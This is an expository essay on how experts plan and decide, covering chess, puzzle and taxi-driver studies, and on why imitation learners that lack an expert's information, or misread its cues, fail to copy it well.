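*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used an enlarged version of noughts and crosses, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. There are about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ positions in which the game is not over, far too many to memorise, but the patterns that matter are few and easy to describe.

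The researchers built a model that chooses a move in five steps:

1. It scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as two pieces in a line with room for two more, and multiplying each count by a weight. It also rewards pieces near the centre, subtracts the opponent's score and adds some random noise.
2. Before each move it leaves out some patterns at random, to represent a player overlooking them.
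3. It scores every legal move and discards those that look much worse than the best one.
4. It follows the most promising line of play, considers the replies, and revises its estimates on the assumption that each side picks what is best for itself.
5. It continues until a random stopping rule ends the search, and then plays the move with the highest estimate.

The researchers fitted the model to a person's moves to obtain three measures. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play the search finds. The drop rate is the chance of overlooking any given pattern. Heuristic quality is how closely the person's scores for positions match the positions' true values.

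In games that 40 people played against each other, the model predicted 41 percent of the moves not used to fit it, well above chance. It also predicted moderately well how long people took to move and which squares they looked at. It predicted people's choices better than an "oracle" that always makes a correct move and chooses at random when several are equally good. Some of that advantage may come from the ties, since optimality doesn't favour one winning move over another. Even so, assuming these players were optimal gave worse predictions than assuming they searched a limited distance ahead and overlooked things.

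Thirty people then learned the game by playing computer opponents for about three and a half hours over five sessions. Between the first session and the last they gained 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63 percent against a player at their starting level. Van Opheusden and colleagues divided the gain as follows.

| Source of the gain | Elo points (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Deeper planning | 36 ± 11 |
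| Fewer overlooked patterns | 46 ± 12 |
| Evaluation of positions | −6.6 ± 3.5 |
| Not explained by the three measures | about 15 |
| Total | 90 ± 26 |

Better attention contributed about as much to players' improvement as deeper planning did. Planning depth increased by roughly a quarter of a move per session, even though players moved faster in later sessions. Their evaluation of positions did not improve.

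People who played for fun improved in similar ways. The researchers analysed 1,000 randomly chosen users of the mobile app Peak who had each played at least 100 games. The users gained about 1.1 Elo points per game, planned further ahead and overlooked fewer patterns. Their evaluation also improved, probably because they began with a poorer sense of which patterns matter than the laboratory group had. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect evaluation to matter more in chess, where the useful patterns are less obvious.

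In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. They planned further ahead when they had more time but played no better. Based on the model, this may be because they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit. A player's results can therefore stay the same while the amount of search changes, which makes Kasparov's results against national teams weaker evidence against search than they first appear.

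A memory test connected the findings to the older work on chess. Nineteen people from the learning study and 19 who had never played looked at boards for ten seconds and then rebuilt them. The experienced group was better at reproducing the patterns that the model uses to evaluate positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that practice makes these patterns clearer to a player, who can then evaluate more positions in the same time and plan further ahead. If they are right, recognition makes deeper search possible, and the two sides in the chess dispute were describing parts of the same process.

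The increase in search depth with practice is better established than the depth itself. The model estimates that people plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than they report and more than some other studies have found. One reason is that the model often keeps searching after its decision has settled. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, which adapts the model to represent an expert, gives an average of 636 expansions per search, each considering all the legal moves from one position. Nobody consciously does that many for a single move. When van Opheusden and colleagues made the model stop earlier, the estimated depth fell but the increase with practice remained. The laboratory results describe the early stages of expertise, since they cover only a few hours of practice, compared with a chess master's ten years.

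### Physics problems and taxi routes

A computational advantage doesn't always produce a better answer. Hambrick (1998) summarises the 1980 study by Larkin, Simon and two colleagues which found that expert physicists work forwards and novices backwards. In one example, the task is to find the speed of a block that has slid to the bottom of a slope with friction. An expert calculates the acceleration from the angle and the friction, then calculates the speed from the acceleration and the length of the slope. A novice starts with an equation for speed, notices that it requires the acceleration, and looks for an equation to calculate it.

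Suppose the slope is 5 metres long, its angle is 30 degrees and the coefficient of friction is 0.2. The acceleration is 9.8 × (sin 30° − 0.2 × cos 30°), or 3.2 metres per second squared, so a block that starts from rest reaches √(2 × 3.2 × 5), or about 5.7 metres per second. Both solvers get this number if they make no mistakes, but the expert gets it sooner.

*Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) presents two computer models, one of a more competent solver and one of a less competent solver. The models differ in how they choose which principle to use and in how automatically they apply it, and they account well for the order in which people apply principles. According to Hambrick's summary, experts mention the quantity they have calculated but not the equation that produced it, which suggests that the calculation has become a single step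 for them. We can reasonably treat an expert's answer to a textbook problem as optimal because the method is exact and a trained person can reach the correct answer with it. For the same reason, a careful novice's answer is just as good.

Planning a taxi route across London is much harder to do exactly. The city has more than 26,000 streets. The Champalimaud Foundation's *London taxi drivers have specialised human mental strategies* (2025) puts the number of possible sequences for a 30-street route at over a billion, which is what you get from two options at each street. In *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning*, Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer, Brunec and colleagues (2025) gave 43 licensed drivers a start and a destination, asked them to call out the route street by street, and timed the pauses. The timings suggest that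 drivers settle the most complicated junctions before they name the first street, even when those junctions are far along the route, and fill in the easier parts afterwards.

Griesbauer, Fernandez Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *London taxi drivers exploit neighbourhood boundaries for hierarchical route planning*, found that drivers took an average of 1.8 seconds between streets when planning a route. If drivers compared whole routes street by street, they should take longer when more streets lie ahead, but distance across the street network made little difference. The boundaries of neighbourhoods such as Soho and Mayfair affected the timing. This fits the idea that drivers first choose which neighbourhoods to pass through and then plan a short route within each.

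Planning by neighbourhood makes the problem manageable, but drivers can miss the shortest route if it cuts through a neighbourhood they have already ruled out. "Rational" in the first study's title describes the order in which drivers make their decisions, which can be sensible even if they do not find the best route. Griesbauer and colleagues tested only taxi drivers, with about 20 years' experience on average, so their results show how experts plan but do not measure experts' advantage over novices.

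### When a familiar answer hides a better one

Recognition can also prevent an expert from finding the best solution. The first idea that comes to mind in a familiar situation can block a better one, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water with jugs. People first solved five puzzles that all required the same method. On the next two, which also had a shorter solution, more than 80 percent kept using the old method. On a later puzzle where only the shorter method worked, 64 percent failed, compared with 5 percent of people who had skipped the first five puzzles.

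Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of Experts*, tested whether experts suffer from the effect in their own field. They showed chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. The position allowed a smothered mate in five moves, a sequence all serious players learn, and a less familiar checkmate in three. Players who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible. A group of weaker players saw only this second version.

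| Players | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not needed |
| International Masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | not tested | 0% |

With the familiar win on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, and Masters about as well as Class B players, a skill gap of about 600 Elo points in both cases. Candidate Masters and Class C players both scored zero, so we can't measure the size of the effect from that comparison. Twelve other experts who saw both solutions badly underestimated the effect, guessing that 59 percent of Candidate Masters would find the shorter win.

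All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a follow-up that tracked the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Players whose position allowed the familiar smothered mate said they were looking for an alternative, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in that mate.

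The grandmasters overcame the effect without searching longer. They found the shorter win in a median of seven seconds, while the players who missed it gave up after eight or nine. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters knew the rarer pattern well enough for it to come to mind that quickly. But a curve fitted to all the experts' results and ratings gives an average grandmaster only a 64 percent chance of finding it, so we shouldn't consider them immune. In a second experiment, which asked for the best move in more ordinary positions, the weaker experts again missed it more often. Neither experiment shows that a novice would beat an expert, since knowing the smothered mate hurts only players who could otherwise find the quicker win.

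These mistakes are systematic, unlike the random slips in the Boltzmann model. Every Candidate Master made the same one, so data from more Candidate Masters would only make it look more like a preference. An observer who assumed the players were optimal might conclude that they enjoy sacrificing the queen, which the smothered mate requires. To recognise the mistake, the observer would also need to know that the players' task was to find the shortest win. In a real game, a win in five moves is worth the same as a win in three, so the smothered mate would be optimal.

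### The best use of limited computation

An expert who falls short of optimal behaviour can still be boundedly optimal, which means doing as well as anyone could with the same brain in the same time. A person is boundedly optimal if no policy they could carry out would earn more on average across the tasks they face. Which policies they could carry out depends on how fast they think, how much they can hold in mind and how long they have to decide. Optimality is a stricter standard because it also counts policies that nobody could carry out. If the best policy of all earns 100 points and the best one within a person's reach earns 80, someone who earns 80 is boundedly optimal and has a suboptimality gap of 20. Simon's satisficers may earn less than 80.

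Some of the evidence suggests that experts use their limited computation well. Chess masters search more in positions that need it, and taxi drivers think about the hardest junctions first. But Rahman, Shtalenkova and colleagues (2024), in *Network Models of Expertise in the Complex Task of Operating Particle Accelerators*, cite reviews of research on typists, programmers and video-game players who keep using inferior methods after years of practice. Someone who types with two fingers could learn to use ten without any increase in mental capacity.

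Rahman and colleagues still regard such people as boundedly rational, because finding a better method is itself a difficult problem. Whether the two-fingered typist is also boundedly optimal depends on whether we count the effort of finding and learning a new method as one of the limits. The Candidate Masters raise a similar question. They had as much time as they wanted and were capable of finding the shorter win, so they did not make the best use of their abilities in that position. But a player who always looked hard for an alternative to a familiar winning move would waste a lot of time over a career, so trusting familiar solutions may be the better policy overall.

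A learner that assumes bounded optimality has to estimate the demonstrator's limits as well as their goals. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) represents these limits as penalties that grow as an agent's decisions and beliefs move away from its defaults. The agent maximises expected reward minus these penalties. For example, a doctor with a large penalty on decisions will treat most patients in much the same way, even when some would benefit from a different treatment. The learner can estimate the penalties from behaviour, but the designer still has to fix some parts of the model in advance.

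### An expert who looks four steps ahead

Suppose a person has to choose one of three paths. Path A gives a reward of 3 at the first step, B gives 10 at the third and C gives 20 at the sixth, and the person values later rewards as much as earlier ones. A novice who looks one step ahead sees only the reward on A and takes that path. An expert who looks four steps ahead sees the rewards on A and B, and takes B. The expert gets more than three times as much as the novice, but still has a suboptimality gap of 10 because C gives 20. The expert could still be boundedly optimal if they face many such choices, can't look further in the time available and have no other way of telling which paths lead to late rewards.

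Suppose an observer knows that B's prize is worth 10 to the expert and wants to know what C's is worth. If the observer assumes the expert is optimal, they will conclude that C's prize is worth at most 10, which is wrong. Seeing the expert choose B another hundred times would only make the observer more confident. The same reasoning applied to the novice, whose prize is worth 3, would put C's at no more than 3, so the expert's skill reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. An observer who knew that the expert looks only four steps ahead would correctly draw no conclusion about C's prize.

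An observer who knows all three prizes can make a different mistake and conclude that the expert is impatient. Suppose the observer assumes that a prize at step n counts for γⁿ times its value. Preferring B to C then requires 10γ³ ≥ 20γ⁶, so γ is at most 0.79. Preferring B to A requires 10γ³ ≥ 3γ, so γ is at least 0.55. A perfectly patient expert therefore seems to discount each step of delay by more than 20 percent.

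The observer could test this by raising the prize on C to 1,000. An impatient person with a γ of 0.55 would switch to C, because it would now be worth about 28 to them and B would be worth less than 2. An expert who can't see the sixth step would still take B.

Few real experts have such a sharp horizon, because they evaluate positions as well as search through them. An expert who looks four steps along path C may recognise a situation that usually turns out well. If they value that situation at 12, they will choose C without seeing the prize. How often this works depends on how many similar situations they have met.

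## What experts know or see that novices and observers do not

Outside board games, most experts also have an informational advantage, meaning that they know or see things that other people don't. A novice who lacks this information will usually perform worse, and an observer who lacks it may misunderstand what the expert is doing. A trainee on a ward round sees the same patients as the consultant, while a program that learns from the hospital's records has no access to them.

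Experts may have three kinds of informational advantage. An expert may know how the task works, as an experienced taxi driver knows that the free road exists and how long it takes. In Markov decision process terms, the driver has better estimates of the transition probabilities. An expert may also be skilled at noticing cues. Anyone can see a rash, and a camera can record it, but a dermatologist knows which features matter. Finally, an expert may have private observations. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns, while the learner has only video of the traffic.

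A learner's options depend on what it doesn't know. It can learn how a task works without the expert's help, for instance by practising in a simulator. The cues the expert relies on are already in the recording, but the learner has to work out which ones matter. Observations that only the expert had are not in the recording, and more demonstrations of the same sort won't supply them.

### A doctor with a test result

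Suppose 30 percent of a doctor's patients are sick. Treating a sick patient is worth 10, treating a healthy one is worth −5, and not treating is worth 0. The doctor sees the result of a perfectly accurate test and treats only the sick. This policy averages 0.3 × 10 = 3 per patient, and no policy does better.

A novice without the test cannot tell the patients apart. Treating everyone yields 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5, or −0.5 per patient, so the novice does best by treating no one, which yields 0. A novice who does this is choosing optimally given what they know, as is the doctor, so the whole difference of 3 per patient comes from the test.

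An expert may also fail to make full use of extra information. A doctor who sees every result but forgets to treat a third of the sick patients earns 2, still far more than any novice can.

To an observer who has the treatment records but not the test results, the patients look identical, and the doctor treats 30 percent of them in no apparent pattern. If the observer knows what each outcome is worth and assumes that the doctor has no test either, the doctor seems to pick the worse option three times in ten. Fitting the Boltzmann model to these choices gives a β of about 1.7, which describes a fairly erratic decision maker, even though the doctor has never made a mistake.

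An observer who wants to infer the doctor's values does no better. If the observer assumes that the doctor is optimal and has no test, only indifference can explain why the doctor treats some of these patients and not others. The observer therefore sets 0.3 times the benefit of treating the sick equal to 0.7 times the harm of treating the healthy, and concludes that the benefit is 2.33 times the harm. This is close to the true ratio of 2 only by coincidence. A doctor who thought the benefit was 100 times the harm would treat the same patients, and the observer would again arrive at 2.33, because the estimate depends only on how common the disease is.

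An observer who saw the test results would avoid the mistake, but would learn only that the doctor prefers to treat the sick and prefers not to treat the healthy. The observer could learn more if the test were less certain. With these payoffs, a doctor should treat anyone whose chance of being sick is above one in three. An observer who knew each patient's chance of being sick could find that cutoff in the records and use it to calculate the ratio of 2.

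### What a copy loses

A behavioural cloner without access to the test learns from the same records to treat 30 percent of patients at random. Although the doctor is optimal and the cloner matches the doctor's treatment rate exactly, the cloner's average reward is 0.3 × −0.5, or −0.15 per patient, which is worse than never treating anyone.

In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2021) proved a general result about imitators that see less than the expert. If such an imitator can represent any policy based on what it sees, and fits the demonstrations as well as possible, it takes each action with the expert's average probability across all the situations that look the same to it. In one of their examples, an expert who knows which end of a corridor holds the goal walks straight there. An imitator that can see only the next few squares steps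 left or right at random until it gets near one end. With the same limited view, a more sensible strategy would be to pick a direction and keep going.

A copy could instead always take the expert's most common action. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026), which trains programs to choose what information to acquire next, uses this rule to calculate the highest rate at which a less informed copy can agree with its expert. A copy that never treats agrees with the doctor 70 percent of the time, which is the highest rate possible. The copy that treats at random agrees only 58 percent of the time, the same score as the people who matched frequencies in Simon's experiment with X's and O's.

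Here the copy with the highest agreement also earns the most, but that is a coincidence too. If treating a sick patient were worth 20, the doctor would behave as before, but the best policy without the test would be to treat everyone, which would earn 2.5 per patient. Because the demonstrations are identical in both cases, they can't show which policy is best without the test. The learner also needs information about the rewards.

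The copy also can't learn from this doctor to get the missing information. If the copy could order the test for 1 per patient, its best policy would be to order it every time and earn 2. But the doctor in the records already has the results and never orders anything. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the most notable failure of copying better-informed experts.

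Weihs and colleagues constructed a game in which imitating an expert who knows more than the learner is especially harmful. The player chooses among four doors. The first has a combination lock and a reward of 1 point behind it, and the combination never changes, so a player can find it by trial and error. Of the other three, one hides a reward of 2 points and two carry a penalty of 2 points, and their positions change every round. An expert who knows the positions opens the right door and earns 2 points. A learner that imitates the expert without knowing the positions opens one of the three unlocked doors at random and loses two thirds of a point on average. If it had never watched the expert, it could have worked out the combination and earned 1 point. Further practice doesn't easily fix this, because the learner now ignores the locked door and would have to enter a long combination correctly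 by chance.

Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, call such experts "impossibly good" because no learner without their information can reproduce what they do. They give conditions that an expert must meet for its advice alone to teach a learner the best policy available with the learner's more limited information. The doctor cannot meet any such conditions, because the advice is the same whether the learner should treat everyone or no one. For these cases they propose ELF Distillation, which also uses rewards from the environment. It did better than several strong alternatives in simulated mazes and a 3D video game.

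ADVISOR, a method from Weihs and colleagues, decides in each situation how much to imitate the expert. An auxiliary policy tries to predict the expert's action from what the learner can see. If d is the difference between this prediction and the expert's actual action, imitation gets a weight of exp(−αd), where α is a constant, and learning from rewards gets the remaining weight. The learner therefore copies the expert when the expert is predictable, and relies mainly on trial and error when the expert seems to act on information the learner can't see. In the doctor's clinic, it would soon discover that treating people at random loses points. Across 13 tasks, ADVISOR outperformed pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and the usual combinations of the two.

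All these remedies need a way to try actions and receive rewards, which engineers often lacked when they turned to demonstrations. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) suggests giving the learner more sensors as an alternative.

### Not knowing which cues matter

A learner that sees everything the expert sees can still go wrong, because the recording doesn't show which parts of the scene the expert was responding to. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) give the example of a program that learns to drive from video. The video shows a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the program brakes, so the program never brakes.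 An identical program trained with the dashboard covered learns to brake for pedestrians instead, and drives well.

De Haan and colleagues call this error causal misidentification, though other researchers usually call it causal confusion. It is the opposite of the doctor's case, because extra information makes the copy worse. To test for it, they added the expert's previous action to the learner's input in five standard control tasks and video games, including Pong. In the games, the action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Experts tend to repeat actions, so the previous action helps to predict the next one. In Pong, copies given this information predicted the expert's moves better on recordings they had not trained on, but scored lower when they played. Across the tasks, these copies either needed many more demonstrations to match copies trained without it or never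 matched them.

An earlier driving study, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, compared two models trained to imitate a demonstrator. The model that was given the car's recent path predicted the demonstrator's actions better than the one that wasn't (0.83 against 0.99 on a measure of prediction error). But when driving, it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions and had 6.5 collisions to the other's 3.4, although the number of collisions varied a lot. Testing the models on held-out recordings would therefore have favoured the one that drove worse.

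As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose learning which features cause the expert's actions. They train one network with a switch for each feature, so it can act on any subset of them. With n features there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each is a hypothesis about which features the expert uses. The learner can test these hypotheses by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to the most different actions, or by acting on different subsets and seeing which earn the most reward. In the two simplest control tasks, the second approach found the right features within tens of attempts. DAgger, a standard method in which the learner acts and the expert labels the situations it reaches, needed hundreds of labels on one task and tens of thousands on the other to get similar results.

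However, asking the expert did not work in the video games, and acting on different subsets of the features requires a reward signal. The method also assumes that the features are separate, and the results got worse when de Haan and colleagues deliberately mixed them in one task.

Later researchers have looked for less demanding ways to find the right cues. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies the starting conditions to identify misleading features and hides them from the learner, without consulting the expert or using rewards. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked during demonstrations. These records come closer to capturing an expert's skill at noticing things, but people also look at things that don't help them, as did the chess players who missed the shorter win.

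*CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The person knows that only the cup matters, but the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and will then fail when someone moves the bowl. An observer inferring a reward function could make the same mistake and conclude that the person likes reaching towards bowls. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, cites a study in which causal confusion also occurred in robots that learned rewards from people's comparisons of different behaviours, even when there were many comparisons.

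### When a copy mistakes its own actions for the expert's

Copying an expert can also prevent a learner from discovering a fact that it lacks at the start but could learn by acting and watching what happens. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain why with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A program studies records of the expert's choices and their outcomes but cannot see what the expert knew.

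The program works perfectly as a predictor. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of one half. Once the expert chooses box 1, it correctly predicts a prize, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. But suppose the program makes the choice itself and picks box 1 at random. It adds that action to the record and predicts a prize with certainty, as though an expert had chosen the box, when the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In the clinic, such a program would treat a patient at random and then infer from the treatment that the patient was sick.

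The solution is to treat the program's own actions differently from the expert's. In the notation of causal inference, P(θ | a) is the probability of a hidden fact θ after seeing someone choose action a, while P(θ | do(a)) is its probability after setting the action oneself. Setting the action without knowing θ gives no evidence about θ, so P(θ | do(a)) equals P(θ), the probability before the action. The program should therefore learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them. This requires knowing which facts influenced the expert's choices, which a record of only actions and outcomes doesn't contain.

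Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, used a game with five levers to measure the harm done when an expert knows something its imitator doesn't. One lever is correct throughout each episode. The expert knows which it is and nearly always pulls it. After each pull, the player gets feedback that is sometimes wrong. The imitator isn't told the correct lever, but has thousands of pulls to find it.

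Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 95 percent of the time and the feedback is right 80 percent of the time. The copy pulls a lever at random and gets negative feedback. The chance that this lever is correct is now only 6 percent. But a copy that treats the pull as the expert's will put the chance at 83 percent, because an expert rarely pulls a wrong lever. It therefore pulls the same lever again, which it then takes as further evidence that the lever is correct.

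Copies that learned only from recordings failed in some settings, where they were still repeating their first choice after 2,000 pulls and were right one time in five. Small changes in the error rates could be enough to make them fail. They succeeded in a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes, because an unreliable expert's choice is weaker evidence about which lever is correct. Copies that treated their own pulls as interventions matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

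Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern with simulated running robots that had to reach a target speed known only to the expert. Giving a behavioural cloner the last five steps of history should have helped it work out the target, but made it run worse. DAgger did not have this problem, because the copy learns from the expert's labels how to recover from its own mistakes. Swamy and colleagues attribute to the same cause earlier researchers' observation that cloned drivers got stuck repeating their last steering, braking or acceleration.

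There is some disagreement about whether recordings alone can fix the problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that targets the copy's reliance on the previous action without letting the copy act during training. Swamy and colleagues reply that such methods can work in simulation but lack strong guarantees, because in problems like the ones they study, only a learner that interacts with the environment can avoid accumulating errors.

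### Experts who see less

Because the problem comes from a difference in information, engineers can also reduce it by showing the expert less. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025), volunteers watched through a robot's cameras and steered its arm by remote control to push a peg into a hole of the same shape. In some sessions, software hid the shape of the hole, so the volunteers had to feel around for the right angle. The recordings given to the learner always showed the full image.

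People took fewer steps with a full view, so their demonstrations were closer to optimal. The researchers then trained robots on demonstrations with a square and a star, and tested them on those shapes and two new ones. They also tried blurring the person's view with random noise instead of hiding the hole.

| What the person saw | Person's success | Robot on square and star | Robot on plus and ellipse (new) |
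|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 100% | 71%, 67% | 20%, 17% |
| Mild noise | 96% | 100%, 88% | 96%, 79% |
| Stronger noise | 95% | 92%, 71% | 58%, 62% |
| Severe noise | 58% | 46%, 38% | 21%, 54% |
| Hole hidden | 100% | 96%, 96% | 100%, 96% |

A demonstrator who can see the hole shows how to insert one particular peg, while one who can't see it shows how to search for the right angle, which works for other pegs too. Robots that learned from the searching demonstrations also did better on the shapes they had trained on, which the researchers attributed to searching being less affected by changes in lighting and small control errors. Severe noise spoiled the demonstrations, so the demonstrator still has to be able to do the task.

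A maze game gave a similar result. People who saw the whole maze took 29 steps on average, while those who saw only their immediate surroundings took 52. Agents trained to imitate either group did well on the training mazes, but only those imitating the second group kept improving on new ones. The longer demonstrations alone don't explain this, because doubling the number of full-view demonstrations to match the total number of steps did not help. Zisselman and colleagues' theory includes an error term that grows with √(I/m), where I is the amount of information about the particular task that the demonstrator uses and m is the number of tasks demonstrated.

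The blindfolded players still count as experts, on the assumption that they act optimally given what they can see. In inverse reinforcement learning, by contrast, an observer who knew the maze's layout would count every detour against them. An observer who assumed that the players could see everything might even conclude that they wanted to reach dead ends.

Song and colleagues studied when hiding information is unnecessary. Their experts were programs that controlled simulated walking and running bodies using exact positions and speeds. The copies received only the last few camera images. Copying did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning when the body moved predictably, since a few images then contain nearly all the information the expert has. Copying fell behind as the researchers added random disturbances to the movements. Training the expert with more disturbance than the copy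 would face improved the copy. Such an expert reacts more smoothly to small differences in position, so the copy's errors in estimating them matter less.

Work from late 2026 takes the idea further. *RAIL* (2026) trains the expert while suppressing only the information that the learner cannot see. Learners trained this way performed best and came closest to their experts in all its test environments. In two of them, ordinary reinforcement learning without an expert beat all the other imitation methods, so learning from a badly matched expert was worse than learning without one. *Racing the Clock* (2026) applies the principle to robots that search for objects, comparing demonstrations by a planner that knows where everything is with those by a planner that has to search room by room.

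### Demonstrators with false beliefs

Suppose a second doctor uses a test that picks out 30 percent of patients at random, but wrongly believes it is as good as the first doctor's test. The second doctor expects the treatments to produce an average gain of 3 per patient. They actually produce an average loss of 0.15, the same as the copy that treats at random. The two doctors' treatment records look the same to an outsider. Only the outcomes differ, because the first doctor's treatments gain 10 each and the second's lose 0.5 each on average.

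An observer can try to infer a person's goals and beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for this, then simplifies it by assuming that the person's beliefs are true. An observer who makes that assumption can learn about the world from what people do, and could tell from the first doctor's treatments which patients were sick. The same reasoning applied to the second doctor would produce a list of sick patients no better than chance.

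*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for learning from demonstrators who are wrong about how a task works. It assumes that people choose nearly optimally for the world as they imagine it, with the random slips of the Boltzmann model. The learner first watches someone do tasks whose goals it already knows, and finds the imagined rules under which their actions make most sense. It then uses those rules to infer the person's goals in new tasks. For the driver who overestimates how long the free road takes, the learner would first watch a few trips on which it knows exactly how much the driver is willing to pay to save time, and work out what the driver believes about the road.

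Watching someone do one known task is usually not enough to infer what they expect their actions to do. If they are aiming for a single target, we can explain anything they do by supposing that they expect every action to lead to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or assume that the person's expectations are close to what the actions really do.

In a simulated grid world, an artificial demonstrator had false beliefs about the effects of its actions. A standard IRL method that assumed the demonstrator's beliefs were correct failed to learn the right rewards, while the two-stage method succeeded. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than the two-stage method.

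They then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. Their actions were best explained by assuming that they expected the game to run more slowly than it did. The researchers used this to build an assistant that estimated where each player expected the craft to go next and fired the thrusters that would take it there. With the assistant, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. They also made 84 actions a minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the craft steady. Players rated how well the game carried out the actions they intended on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of 5.25 with the assistant and 2.75 without it.

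This is good evidence that the assistant was useful, but weaker evidence that it had identified what the players believed. Nobody can check the inferred physics against what a player actually believes. The assistant also made the craft move 30 percent more slowly, which would probably make the game easier whatever the players believed. Reddy and colleagues also mention that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones take too much thought. In that case the error comes from the limits of their planning, and correcting their beliefs would not remove it.

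The players were also beginners at a game they found confusing. Practice should correct beliefs that lead to a visible crash, so an experienced pilot is unlikely to be wrong about gravity. But practice may not correct a belief whose consequences the expert never sees. If nobody reports what happened to the patients, the second doctor could work for decades without discovering that the test is worthless.

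## How close real experts come to the best possible choice

A record of what happened to the patients would have shown that the second doctor's test was worthless. Few tasks have an equally independent check on how close an expert comes to the best possible choice, but chess does once only a few pieces remain.

### Solved chess endings

Computers can solve chess positions with only a few pieces by working backwards from every possible final position, though this is infeasible for the whole game. The result is a tablebase, which lists whether each position is a win, loss or draw if both sides play perfectly. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used a tablebase that covers every position with up to six pieces. They found such positions in about 200 million games that amateurs had played online and about 1 million games from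 international tournaments between the world's strongest players. For each position, they looked up every move the player could have made.

They called a move a blunder if it worsened the result the player could force, for example by turning a certain win into a draw. They excluded lost positions, which can't get worse. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

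Blunder rates fell smoothly as players' ratings rose, then began to level off among the strongest players, who still made mistakes. The rates also depended on what Anderson and colleagues call blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 10 of 20 legal moves are blunders, the potential is 0.5, and someone who moved at random would blunder half the time. A simple formula roughly fits what players actually did. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, so that with a blunder potential of p,

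blunder rate = p / (c − (c − 1)p)

The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players, which gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Random mover | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Whether the best players in the world are nearly optimal therefore depends on the position. They are nearly optimal in easy endings, but they go wrong about one time in twelve when nine out of ten moves are wrong. In the actual games, players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the available moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

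Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict blunders from a sample in which half the decisions were blunders, so that guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The program was right 75 percent of the time when it used measures of the position's difficulty, mainly its blunder potential. It was right only 55 percent of the time using the two players' ratings and 53 percent using the time left on the clock, and adding either to the difficulty measures did not improve its predictions.

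Skill still matters. A player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200, because a small advantage on each move adds up over a game. When the researchers compared decisions in the same position, ratings alone predicted blunders correctly 62 percent of the time. But the position usually gives more information than the player's rating about whether a particular decision was optimal.

Chess players find it hard to tell where others have gone wrong. In an online quiz, 720 people recruited from chess forums looked at pairs of positions and guessed which one White had blundered in. They were right 69 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the program.

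### When stronger players make more mistakes

Some endings came up thousands of times in the amateur games, so the researchers could compare players of different ratings in the same position. In several of these positions, stronger players blundered as often as weaker ones, and in several others they blundered more often.

A hidden goal, such as giving something up now for better chances later, doesn't explain this in the examples that Anderson and colleagues present. The player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so letting the win go gained nothing. Private information can't explain it either, since both players see the whole board. The researchers did not identify the cause. Stronger players may be applying a habit that usually works, as the masters did in the Einstellung experiments, but that is a guess.

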